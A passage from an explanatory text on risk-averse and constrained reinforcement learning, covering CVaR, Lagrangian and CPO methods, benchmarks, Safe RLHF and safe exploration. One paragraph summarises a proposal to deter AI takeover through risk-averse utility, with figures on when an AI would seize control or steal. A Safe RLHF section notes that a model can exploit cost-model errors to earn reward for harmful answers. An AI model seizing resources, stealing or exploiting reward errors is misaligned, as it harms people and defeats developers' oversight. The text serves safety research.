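A simpler objective is the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With a weight of 0.01, A is worth 85 − 42.75 = 42.25, so the robot prefers B. But C has a variance of 41,083, because 1,000 is so far from 70. Its value is 116.5 − 410.8 = −294.3, so the robot rejects C even though its high variance comes from a possible large gain.

Changing the weight doesn't fix this. The robot chooses C at weights below about 0.0009, A between 0.0009 and 0.0035, and B above 0.0035. A is the only route on which the robot can be damaged.

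This breaks *monotonicity*, a rule that *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) proposes for every sensible measure of risk in robotics. If one robot car costs less than another whatever the weather, it should count as less risky. By the same reasoning, B should never count as better than C.

Variance can also be low when a policy is seriously dangerous. A policy that normally earns 100 but loses 10,000 once in a million runs has a variance of only about 102, so the penalty is about one point. García and Fernández add that optimising mean minus variance is computationally intractable in general.

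### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or *CVaR*, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 10%, the worst outcomes for route A are the 5% of trips that end in damage, which return −200, and another 5% that are ordinary trips, which return 100. The CVaR is therefore (−200 + 100)/2 = −50. Some authors, especially in finance, measure losses instead of returns, so the worst outcomes are the highest values.

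*Value at risk*, or VaR, is the return at the edge of this worst fraction. For A it is 100, because the worst 10% of outcomes includes some undamaged trips. VaR is the same whether damage subtracts 200 points or 2 million, whereas CVaR gets worse as the penalty grows.

A lower level α makes the robot more cautious. CVaR equals the ordinary mean at α = 100% and approaches the worst case as α approaches zero. When α is at least 5%, the CVaR of A is 100 − 15/α, so the robot chooses B over A at every level below 50%.

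CVaR is a *coherent* risk measure. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) lists the four properties of coherent measures, including monotonicity. Another is that scaling every outcome scales the risk by the same factor, so the choice of units doesn't affect the agent's decisions. Every coherent measure can also be written as an average under the worst of several probability distributions.

For CVaR, these are all the distributions in which no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as the agent estimates. With α at 10%, the chance of damage on route A could be up to ten times the estimated 5%, or 50%. The average would then be 0.5 · 100 − 0.5 · 200, which is again −50. CVaR therefore gives some protection against wrong odds, but none if the agent has estimated the chance of damage as zero, since ten times zero is zero.

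At a moderate α, very rare disasters can have almost no effect on CVaR. The policy that loses 10,000 once in a million runs has a 10% CVaR of 99.9, but its value under exponential utility with β = −0.01 is about −8,600. A designer who worries about such events would have to choose a much smaller α, which makes training harder.

### Why few runs teach the agent anything

The usual way to train for CVaR is to let the agent complete a batch of runs, keep the worst fraction α and discard the rest. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give the update as

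update = (1/(αN)) · sum over the kept runs of (R − q) · ∇ log π

N is the number of runs, R is the return of a run, and q is the cutoff return for the worst fraction of runs. ∇ log π is the direction that makes a run's actions more likely. Since R − q is never positive for a kept run, the update makes that run's actions less likely, in proportion to how far its return fell below q.

Suppose the robot takes route A on all 20 runs of a batch and α is 10%, so the program keeps two runs. In 36% of batches, no run ends in damage. Both kept runs then earned 100, which is also q, so the update is zero. In 38% of batches, exactly one run ends in damage, and that run provides the entire update. In about 8%, three or more runs end in damage, so both kept runs earned −200 and the update is again zero.

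Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Return Capping* that the method discards 95% of all runs at a level of 5%. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates the effective sample size as the level times the number of runs, so at the 5% level only about 50 of 1,000 runs would count.

The discarded runs are also the best ones. Some of them probably went well because the agent tried something useful, especially early in training, but it can't learn from them. Researchers call this *blindness to success*.

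The update can even point in the wrong direction. Suppose the robot nearly always takes A and occasionally takes B. With large batches, q is 100. Runs on A fall short of 100 by 15 points on average and runs on B by 30, so the updates make B rarer. If the robot takes B on more than about 5% of runs, q drops to 70. Runs on A then fall short by 13.5 points on average and runs on B never do, so the updates make B more common. An agent that has already settled on A may therefore never switch to B, even though B has the higher CVaR.

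The best action can also depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, so Mead and colleagues add the running total to the state. Applying CVaR separately at every step instead makes learning easier, but they warn that the result is hard to interpret and can be too cautious or too optimistic.

### Getting more out of each run

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines two remedies. It starts training with the ordinary mean and gradually lowers α to its target, so the agent first learns from successes. It also samples dangerous situations more often than they normally occur. This sampling requires at least partial control over the environment's randomness, which usually means a simulator. Mead and colleagues add that lowering α gradually can leave the agent stuck on the policy with the highest mean, as in the example with routes A and B.

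Their own method, Return Capping, keeps every run but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. They prove that the policy with the highest average capped return also has the highest CVaR if the cap equals the VaR of the policy with the highest CVaR. For the choice between A and B, this cap is 70. A's average capped return is then 0.95 · 70 − 0.05 · 200 = 56.5, and B's is 70. With a cap above about 84, A's average would be higher than B's.

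The designer doesn't usually know the right cap, so the program estimates it from recent batches and never lets it fall below a chosen minimum. In a maze where the short path led past a guard who sometimes imposed a large penalty, the agent learned to take the longer, safe path in all six training runs with Return Capping. The standard CVaR update never produced a policy that reached the goal. With a stronger version built on PPO, the agent learned the safe path in two of six runs and the risky path in one, and failed to reach the goal in the other three.

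The results depended on the minimum cap. In the mazes, the theoretically correct value worked worse than a lower value, because the agent settled on the short path before it discovered the long one. In a simulated moon landing, finding the minimum that worked required training an ordinary agent first, which took another 400,000 steps.

Luo and Delage use the fact that CVaR at 10% is the average of the returns at every level from 0% to 10%, that is, of all the VaR values in that range. Their objective is

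(1 − ω) · CVaR + ω · average VaR up to α

for a weight ω between 0 and 1. Both parts are equal, so the goal doesn't change. But an agent can learn VaR step by step, much as Q-learning learns ordinary values, and this lets every run contribute.

Luo and Delage tested the method on a maze, a moon landing and a balancing task. In each, they added random rewards to one region so that a cautious agent should avoid it. With only 20 runs per update, their method learned the cautious behaviour in all three tasks. Return Capping also earned high returns but did not consistently avoid the noisy region. This is good evidence that the method makes better use of the data, but the tasks were small and their danger was artificial. They also leave open whether the VaR part converges from an arbitrary starting point.

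Measuring the CVaR of a finished policy also takes many runs, since most of them contain no failure. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) covers cases where a program can sample different parts of a random process separately. For the robot, these might be the crowd's behaviour and the delays at traffic lights. The program uses a small pilot study to estimate how much each part affects the worst outcomes, then takes most of its remaining samples from the parts with the largest effect. With enough samples, and under some technical conditions, the result is as accurate as if the designer had known from the start how best to divide the samples.

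### Risk-averse language models

Researchers have recently applied the same objectives to language models. CVaR can make rare harmful answers less likely by focusing training on the model's worst-rated outputs. Earlier methods fixed the risk level during training, but *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives it to the model as an input, so a user can later adjust how cautious the model is without retraining it.

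Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes using exponential utility to make AIs risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, as a defence against systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. With β = −0.01 per dollar, an AI values even unlimited wealth only slightly more than a few hundred dollars. It would cooperate in return for a 51% chance of receiving about $394 rather than take a 50% chance of seizing control of everything. An AI that maximised its expected resources would demand more than half of everything.

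This works only if the AI considers payment more likely than a successful takeover, so it wouldn't stop an AI that was nearly certain it would succeed. Too much caution can also lead the AI to steal. At β = −0.1, it would rather take a 99% chance of stealing $10 than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

Training can produce risk-averse preferences, but not precisely. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four language models to behave as though such a description were always in their instructions. They then changed the format of the test questions, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words. In the best results, the two Qwen models made cautious choices 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original question format. For the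 two Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question that tested whether it would still take a good gamble, and all four models preferred immediate rewards more than before.

### A price instead of a prohibition

None of these objectives forbids an action. Most of them only raise the reward an agent requires to take a risk. Suppose an undamaged trip through the crowd earned more than 100 points, with the same 5% chance of losing 200. With 10% CVaR, the robot would choose the crowd over route B once the reward exceeded 340 points. With exponential utility at β = −0.01, about 201 points would be enough. The worst-case objective would reject the crowd however large the reward, but it would choose the crowd if every alternative had a lower worst case.

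A risk-averse objective also doesn't stop the agent from taking dangerous actions to learn. An agent that explores with ε-greedy still picks some actions at random, whatever objective it uses to rank them. Most of these methods also need examples of bad outcomes. Heger's rule lowers the estimate for route A to −200 only after a trip that ends in damage, and a CVaR update contains no information about damage unless some run in the batch ended in it. Robust optimisation can avoid a danger the agent has never met, but only if at least one model in the set includes that danger.

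All of these objectives measure harm through the reward. If the robot knocks down a pedestrian and still earns its full 100 points, that trip counts as one of its best, and a risk-averse objective won't make the robot avoid it. The designer has to subtract points for the collision, or measure the harm separately and set a limit on it.

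## Setting a limit on expected harm

The delivery robot's cost could be the number of pedestrians it knocks down, counted separately from its reward. If the designer limits the expected cost, the robot faces what researchers call a *constrained Markov decision process*. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) define it as finding the policy that

maximises E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

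subject to E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Here cₜ is the cost at step t, d is the limit and E is the average. A designer can add more costs, each with its own limit.

Suppose the route through the crowd earns 90 points but the robot knocks somebody down on 10% of trips, while the detour earns 80 points and is safe. If the limit is an average of 0.05 collisions per trip, the best policy picks a route by tossing a coin, which earns 85 points on average and causes exactly 0.05 expected collisions per trip. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, but with a limit on expected harm, the best policy may have to be random.

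Linear programming, a standard technique, finds the best policy when the number of states is finite and the world model is exact. In most robot tasks, the agent has to learn the policy instead.

### Raising and lowering the price of harm

The most common approach is the *Lagrangian method*, which turns the limit into a price. The agent maximises

return − λ · (cost − d)

where λ is the price of one unit of cost, also called the Lagrange multiplier. A program adjusts the price during training:

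1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure the average cost.
2. Update the policy to increase the return minus λ times the cost.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η · (average cost − d)), where η is a step size.
4. Repeat.

The price therefore rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. The table shows the robot's first rounds if η is 600, the price starts at 0, and the robot always switches immediately to the route that is worth more.

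| Round | Price of a collision | Value of the crowd | Value of the detour | Collisions per trip | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 80 | 0.10 | +30 |
| 2 | 30 | 87 | 80 | 0.10 | +30 |
| 3 | 60 | 84 | 80 | 0.10 | +30 |
| 4 | 90 | 81 | 80 | 0.10 | +30 |
| 5 | 120 | 78 | 80 | 0 | −30 |
| 6 | 90 | 81 | 80 | 0.10 | +30 |

From round 4 on, the robot alternates between the two routes. Its average cost over these rounds is 0.05, but in every other round it collides twice as often as the limit allows.

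A fixed penalty would do worse. At 99 points per collision, the robot would always drive through the crowd, and at 101 it never would. Achiam and colleagues found a similar jump with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. With a penalty of 1, it heavily violated this constraint, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

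In practice, training also oscillates because a neural network changes gradually. The penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) keeps rising while the policy catches up, so it is too high by the time harm is back at the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats this as a control engineering problem. The ordinary update reacts only to the excess harm accumulated over time. The paper adds one term for the current excess and another for how fast harm is changing, so the weight can rise before harm gets far above the limit.

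Researchers are still working on the same problem. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a temporary surcharge that applies only while the cost is above the limit:

effective price = λ + α · excess / (sensitivity)²

The sensitivity is how sharply the expected harm responds to a small change in the policy, and α sets the strength of the correction. When the response is sharp, the correction is small, because a large one would overshoot. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) adds a squared penalty, which steadies the Lagrange multiplier and brings the policy within the limit sooner, though training took almost three times as long as with a simpler Lagrangian method.

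The penalty per unit of harm can also change after training. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that adapt to a new task from their own recent episodes, and one of its methods updates the penalty after each episode. The method caps the penalty at the highest tested value at which the agent still earns at least 75% of the return it would earn with a penalty of zero. If keeping harm within the limit required a larger penalty, the agent would presumably exceed the limit.

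### Constrained policy optimisation

With the Lagrangian method, only the final policy is supposed to meet the limit. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep every policy during training close to meeting the limit. Achiam and colleagues presented it as the first general method of this kind for neural networks.

At each update, CPO looks for the new policy with the largest estimated gain in return, under two conditions:

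- The current cost plus the estimated change in cost is at most d.
- The distance between the new policy and the old one is at most δ.

The second condition is necessary because the estimates come from episodes that the old policy produced, so they are accurate only for similar policies. Researchers call the set of sufficiently similar policies the *trust region*. Achiam and colleagues prove that if the program solves this problem exactly,

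cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε measures how much the new policy's choice of actions can change the expected future cost in any one state. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400ε, so even an ε of 0.01 would allow the cost to exceed the limit by about 14.

The practical algorithm also approximates the problem, because solving it exactly takes too much computation for large networks. It sometimes takes a bad step that puts it above the limit. If it can't find an update that meets both conditions, it makes one aimed only at reducing the cost. In the original experiments it worked much better than the bound suggests. The cost went almost directly to the limit in every environment, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot.

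Wachi and colleagues later listed CPO as having no guarantee of safety, during or after training, probably because of these approximations. When Belouadah and colleagues tested it with a cost limit of 25, its final cost was 33.3 on one task with a simulated car and 27.4 on another. CPO matters today mainly because it introduced the idea of checking the cost at every update, which many later methods adopted.

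### What an average limit permits

A limit of 0.05 failures per episode allows about 500 failures in 10,000 episodes. If an agent uses a safe policy in three quarters of its episodes, it can use a policy that fails 20% of the time in the rest and still meet the limit.

The agent gains nothing by staying below the limit, so it tends to cause as much harm as the limit allows. In the simpler environments that Achiam and colleagues tested, CPO kept harm almost exactly at the limit. A designer should therefore expect about that much harm, and sometimes more.

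The average in the formula also covers different starting situations. If it rains on a quarter of days, the robot could fail on 20% of rainy trips and no dry ones, and still meet the limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) defines the limit so that it applies from every starting state, which would rule this out. But its tests, like most others, measure the average cost over many episodes, so a policy could pass them and still be dangerous in the rain.

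### Stricter limits

Suppose the robot has three possible policies. The first scrapes the kerb on every trip, at a cost of 0.05. The second knocks somebody down on 5% of trips, at a cost of 1. The third causes a serious accident on one trip in 1,000, at a cost of 50. All three meet a limit of 0.05 on the average cost per trip, but they differ on other measures, such as the highest cost of a single trip.

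| Measure | Scrapes | Collisions | Serious accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per trip | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share of trips with a cost of 1 or more | 0% | 5% | 0.1% |
| CVaR of the cost at 1% | 0.05 | 1 | 5 |
| Highest cost of any trip | 0.05 | 1 | 50 |

A *limit on probability* restricts how often the cost may reach a given level. If at most 1% of trips may have a cost of 1 or more, the robot can't use the second policy. It can use the third, because the limit doesn't depend on how bad an accident is.

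A *limit on the CVaR of the cost* restricts the average cost of the highest-cost episodes, just as the CVaR of the return averages the lowest-return ones. A limit of 1 at the 1% level excludes the policy with the serious accidents and allows the other two. *TRC* (2023) adapts CPO's trust-region approach to this type of limit.

If every failure does the same harm and an episode can have at most one, a CVaR limit is equivalent to a tighter limit on average harm. When each failure counts as 1, a limit of 0.05 on the CVaR at 10% allows failures in 0.5% of episodes. An average limit of 0.005 would allow the same failure rate and be easier to train for.

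The strictest common form is a *limit at every step*:

c(s, a, s′) ≤ w for every transition that can occur

If a collision has a harm of 1 and w is 0.5, the policy must never cause a collision, however safe its other trips are. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) argues that many critical requirements have this form. For example, a robot holding a glass must not let go until the glass is on a stable surface, and careful releases at other times don't make up for dropping it.

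An agent can exceed even a strict limit. Zhao and colleagues describe one method, conservative safety critics, that keeps drawing actions from the policy until it finds one whose future harm, according to a learned estimate, is low enough. If the estimate is wrong, the chosen action can still be unsafe.

### How well current methods keep the limit

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safe exploration. OpenAI released *Safety Gym* alongside the paper, providing simulated environments for comparing methods. The *GUARD* benchmark (2023) found Lagrangian methods the safest overall. Methods based on CPO earned about as much reward as unrestricted agents but became less safe as the robots became more complex.

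Tomilin and colleagues published a larger comparison in June 2026, using eight simulated robot tasks with three levels of difficulty each. For example, the robots have to reach goals without touching hazards, walk without exceeding a speed limit, or crawl under a low ceiling. The researchers trained every method ten times on each version, for 500 million steps, and counted the final policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below 25.

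| Method | How it treats cost | Safe at level 1 (of 8) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Highest safe reward (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed price | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts the price | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| PPO with PID | Adjusts the price as Stooke and colleagues propose | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
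| P3O | Increases a penalty while the limit is exceeded | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each update, much as CPO does | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and reducing cost | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The fixed penalty worked on seven of the easiest tasks but only two of the hardest. The ordinary Lagrangian method stayed within the limit on 23 of 24 versions but rarely earned the most reward. P3O earned the most reward more often than any other method but exceeded the limit on seven versions.

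Sauté did surprisingly badly in these tests: on most tasks it behaved much like PPO with no limit. It is meant to meet a stricter limit, on the total harm in every episode, and Wachi and colleagues say it is guaranteed to do so once training has converged. Apparently, 500 million steps were not enough for training to converge.

The safety results are probably more reliable than the ranking by reward. Tomilin and colleagues found that the two Lagrangian methods and FOCOPS kept harm near the limit under most training settings. Rewards depended much more on settings unrelated to safety. On a task where the robot pushes a block, changing one standard PPO setting raised the rewards of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. Results from only a few training runs can also be misleading. With three runs per method, the uncertainty in the final score averaged about 40%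 of the score, compared with 22% for five runs.

These agents received measurements such as joint positions and distances to hazards. Given camera images instead, even PPO without a limit learned nothing useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the agents earned less reward and had more difficulty staying within the limit.

Tightening the limit is possible but reduces the reward. PPO-Lagrangian adapted when Tomilin and colleagues changed the limit from 25 to 15 or 35. Lowering it by 10 reduced the reward by much more than raising it by 10 increased it.

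### Violations during training

Agents that finish training within the limit often exceed it while they learn. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods on the easiest version of a task where a simulated humanoid has to obey a speed limit. All four met the limit on expected harm at the end, but only FOCOPS met it throughout training. P3O exceeded the limit of 25 by more than 25 on average. On two navigation tasks, every method had noticeable violations.

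Belouadah and colleagues counted violations on nine tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They counted one violation for each round of training in which the average cost was above the limit, so one violation can include many collisions. Depending on the task, PPO-Lagrangian had between 28 and 214 violations per training run and took 5 to 26 rounds on average to get back within the limit. Their method had between 13 and 123 and took 2 to 8 rounds. It recovered faster on all nine tasks and had fewer violations on seven. It also ended below the limit on every task, while PPO-Lagrangian ended above it on four, in two cases by less than 1. The surcharge helps with recovery, but it applies only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

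When Achiam and colleagues set the initial penalty weight to 1,000 on two simple tasks, the agent stayed within the limit, but its return could suffer substantially. They also point out that a high initial weight may not be enough, because the weight falls while the agent is behaving safely. In one of their experiments, a four-legged robot roughly met the limit until it learned to run after about 350 updates, when the harm it caused began to rise faster than the weight.

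An agent that trains outside a simulator therefore needs another safeguard, such as a shield, if a single violation is unacceptable.

### Limiting harmful answers from language models

Developers of language models face a similar trade-off, because a model that answers every question helpfully will also help people do harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people combine helpfulness and harmlessness in a single judgement, the reward model can't separate them.

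In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers rank answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and label each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. A reward model learns from the first ranking. A cost model learns from the second ranking and the labels, and gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative one. PPO then trains the language model with an adjustable weight on the cost, much as in the robot tasks. Some of the same researchers had already tried this in *BeaverTails* (2023), where training lowered the predicted cost and raised the predicted reward.

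Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Since that is hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead. This limit is weaker than it is in the robot tasks, where costs are never negative, because a very harmless answer can offset a harmful one. For example, four answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 4 average zero, even though one in five is harmful. The designer can require an average below zero to leave a margin.

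The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small model, and from the second round on they added prompts that had produced harmful answers in deliberate attacks. On their test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also rated the final model as more helpful. Its gains in Elo rating correspond to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original model on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

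The new prompts and human judgements in each round probably account for part of this improvement. A comparison with seven fixed weights on harm, between 0.01 and 100, is a better test of the adjustable weight. The lowest and highest fixed weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but according to GPT-4's judgements of the answers, they still improved the model less than the adjustable weight did.

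The limit also applies only to what the cost model predicts. In the last two rounds, this model's classification of answers as safe or unsafe was wrong for about 15% of test answers. The language model can earn reward from harmful answers that the cost model classifies as safe, much as an agent can exploit errors in a shield's sensors.

Later methods keep the separate scores but change the limit or how they enforce it:

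- **Images.** *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle both images and text. It divides the training signal by 1 + λ, so at a price of 9, harm has a weight of 90% and helpfulness 10%.
- **Confidence.** *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. The newer method requires the model to meet the limit with high probability.
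- **Fixed penalties.** *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable price with a fixed penalty.
- **No change to the model.** *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model as it is and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

The last of these papers also describes two other approaches. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, which trains the model directly on examples. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, not just their average.

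## Exploring outward from a region known to be safe

A shield keeps an agent out of an unvisited state unless a world model shows that the state is safe. An agent with only a risk-averse objective or a cost limit may have to enter the state to find out whether it is safe. In an approach between these two, the agent starts in a small region that the designer knows to be safe. It enters a new state once measurements from the states it has visited show that the new state is safe and that the agent will be able to get back.

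A Mars rover needs both conditions, because it could enter a crater undamaged and still be unable to climb back out if the walls are too steep.

### A way back with a given probability

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by the way back. The agent starts in a home state and follows an exploration policy. At some random moment T, the operator recalls it, perhaps because fuel is running low, and the agent switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is *δ-safe* if some return policy meets the condition

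probability of reaching home from the state at time T ≥ δ

This probability accounts for the timing of the recall, the randomness in the agent's moves, and the agent's uncertainty about the world. Moldovan and Abbeel represent that uncertainty as a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible world model. The recall happens with probability 1 − γ at each step, so at γ = 0.99 it happens after about 100 steps on average.

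The designer chooses the safety level, δ. A level of 1 is too strict for most environments, because some very unlucky sequence of events could break the machine.

### Three simpler definitions that fail

Safety is a property of the whole policy rather than of single actions, so a designer can't simply label each state or action as safe or unsafe and forbid the unsafe ones. Suppose the delivery robot can cross an icy bridge, with a 10% chance on each crossing that it slides into the canal. It gets home with probability 0.81 if it makes one round trip and 0.66 if it makes two. At a safety level of 0.8, the shorter plan is acceptable and the longer one isn't, although both use the same action in the same states. Heck and colleagues met the same obstacle with shields that allow a small risk.

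The robot can also fail to return even though a way back exists in every world that could be true, because it may not know which way to take. Suppose it could go through a one-way gate into a yard with two doors. One door leads home and the other into the canal, and the robot can't tell which is which. In either case, some policy brings the robot home, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition avoids this problem by requiring a single return policy for all the possible worlds.

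The last shortcut, checking safety in the average of the possible worlds, can make an unsafe action look safe. Suppose the yard has only one door, which is either always unlocked or always locked, with equal probability. In the average world, the door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get out eventually. In reality, the robot has a 50% chance of staying in the yard forever.

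### A stricter condition that is easier to check

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Their proof turns 3SAT, the logic problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, into a map. The way home has one stage for each condition, with three routes through each stage, and the unknown values determine which routes are open. The agent has some chance of getting home exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution.

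They therefore replace the condition with a stricter one. Their algorithm uses the average world but subtracts a penalty for every move whose outcome is uncertain. They prove that the result never overstates the chance of getting home. If a move either always works or never works, and the agent believes with probability p that it works, the penalty is 2p(1 − p).

For the door, p is 0.5 and the penalty is also 0.5. If v is the calculated chance of getting home from the yard, each attempt costs the penalty, succeeds half the time, and otherwise leaves the robot where it was:

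v = −0.5 + 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · v

The solution is v = 0, which is below the true chance of 0.5 and so errs on the side of caution, as it should. Moldovan and Abbeel found that the penalty was twice as large as necessary in their terrain experiments. Halving it here would give exactly 0.5.

With this correction, the program can plan in two steps:

1. Find the return policy that gives the highest value v(s) for each state s. This is an ordinary Markov decision process.
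2. Find the exploration policy with the highest reward, including a bonus for visiting poorly known states, subject to

E[ sum over t of γᵗ · ( (1 − γ) · v(sₜ) − γ · penaltyₜ ) ] ≥ δ

The second step is to solve a constrained Markov decision process, with a minimum chance of returning in place of a maximum cost. The solution is usually a random policy, and an agent following a random policy sometimes wandered without learning much. The agent therefore takes the safest of the actions to which the policy gives a positive probability, updates its belief with what it observes, and plans again.

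### Tests on grids and on a map of Mars

In the first experiments, a simulated agent explored a grid whose squares had heights from 1 to 5. It could descend any number of levels at once but climb only one at a time, and it could see the heights of neighbouring squares. In one example, moving east was safe with probability 0.8, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. The algorithm counted the 20% risk twice, so it made the move only when the required safety level was lower than 0.8.

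On randomly generated grids, agents with the safety condition uncovered more of the map than agents without it, even though a restriction usually reduces performance. The restriction helped because an agent that drops into a pit stops exploring.

Moldovan and Abbeel then simulated a rover on a real height map of a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars, which they divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 5 degrees and descend slopes of up to 45 degrees. They measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain (the entropy of its height model) fell over 15,000 time steps.

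| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety condition | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover without a safety condition soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that checked its safety in the average world did just as badly, even at a safety level of 0.98. At a level of 1, safe exploration was impossible.

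These results come from one area and measure how much the rover learned, not how often it would have failed to get home. A safety level of 0.98 applies to each plan separately, and the algorithm makes a new plan after every step, with the agent's current position as the new home. If 100 plans each used up their full 2% risk independently, the chance that none of them failed would be about 13%.

Planning was slow as well. At 5.9 seconds per step, 15,000 steps take about a day of computing on the hardware of 2012.

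### SafeMDP

SafeMDP, the 2016 algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, is faster because it separates the question of whether a state is dangerous from the question of whether the agent can travel there and back, which Moldovan and Abbeel handle together. The agent knows exactly where each move will take it, but it doesn't know each state's safety value in advance. It must stay in states where this value is at or above a threshold h, and it can measure the value of its current state with some noise.

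A *Gaussian process* turns the measurements into an estimate for every state. This is a statistical model that also provides a margin of error, which is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. The program uses it to calculate a lower bound and an upper bound for each state:

estimate ± √β · standard deviation

The factor β determines how cautious the agent is. The program keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so once a state is classified as safe, it stays classified that way.

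A new state joins the region only if it passes three tests:

- **Safe.** Some state in the region has a lower bound high enough to vouch for the new one. If L is the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance, the test is: lower bound − L · distance ≥ h.
- **Reachable.** The agent can get there from the region in one move.
- **Returnable.** A path leads from the new state back to the region, and every state on the path passes the first test.

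The agent could now measure anywhere in the region, but most measurements would not enlarge it. SafeMDP identifies *expanders*, which are states where a measurement as high as the current upper bound would certify at least one new state as safe. The agent takes the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest gap between its bounds, measures there, and repeats the tests. It stops when no expanders remain or when the gap at each of them is at most ε, a precision that the designer sets.

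### A line of cells

Suppose the delivery robot explores a row of cells numbered from 0 and can drive in either direction. The safety threshold is 0, and the safety value changes by at most 1 from one cell to the next. The robot starts in cell 0, which the designer knows to be safe. It doesn't know the true values in the table.

| Cell | True value | Lower bound after measuring | Cells it newly certifies |
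|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | Not needed | – |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | None |
| 4 | −0.3 | Never visited | – |
| 5 | 0.5 | Never visited | – |
| 6 | 1.2 | Never visited | – |

The measurement in cell 0 shows that the value is at least 1.5 in cell 1 and at least 0.5 in cell 2. Cell 3 could be as low as −0.5, so the robot may not enter it yet. A measurement in cell 2 then gives a lower bound of 1.2 there, so cell 3 must be at least 0.2. A measurement in cell 3 gives a lower bound of 0.4, so cell 4 could still be as low as −0.6.

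The upper bound in cell 3 determines whether the robot keeps measuring there. If the bound is 1.3, a better measurement might still certify cell 4 as safe, so cell 3 is an expander. Once the bound falls below 1, no measurement in cell 3 can certify cell 4, and exploration ends. The robot never reaches cells 5 and 6, although both are safe, because the only way to them is through cell 4.

The robot would also stop if cell 4 were safe, with a value of, say, 0.1. The true value in cell 3 is 0.6, so even after a perfect measurement there, the value in cell 4 could be as low as −0.4 as far as the robot can tell. A safe, reachable state can therefore remain off-limits because no neighboring state has a high enough value to show that it is safe.

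The return test would matter if the robot could drive down a kerb between cells 2 and 3 but not back up. Cell 3 would then pass the safety and reachability tests but fail the return test, so the robot would stay in cells 0 to 2.

### What complete exploration means

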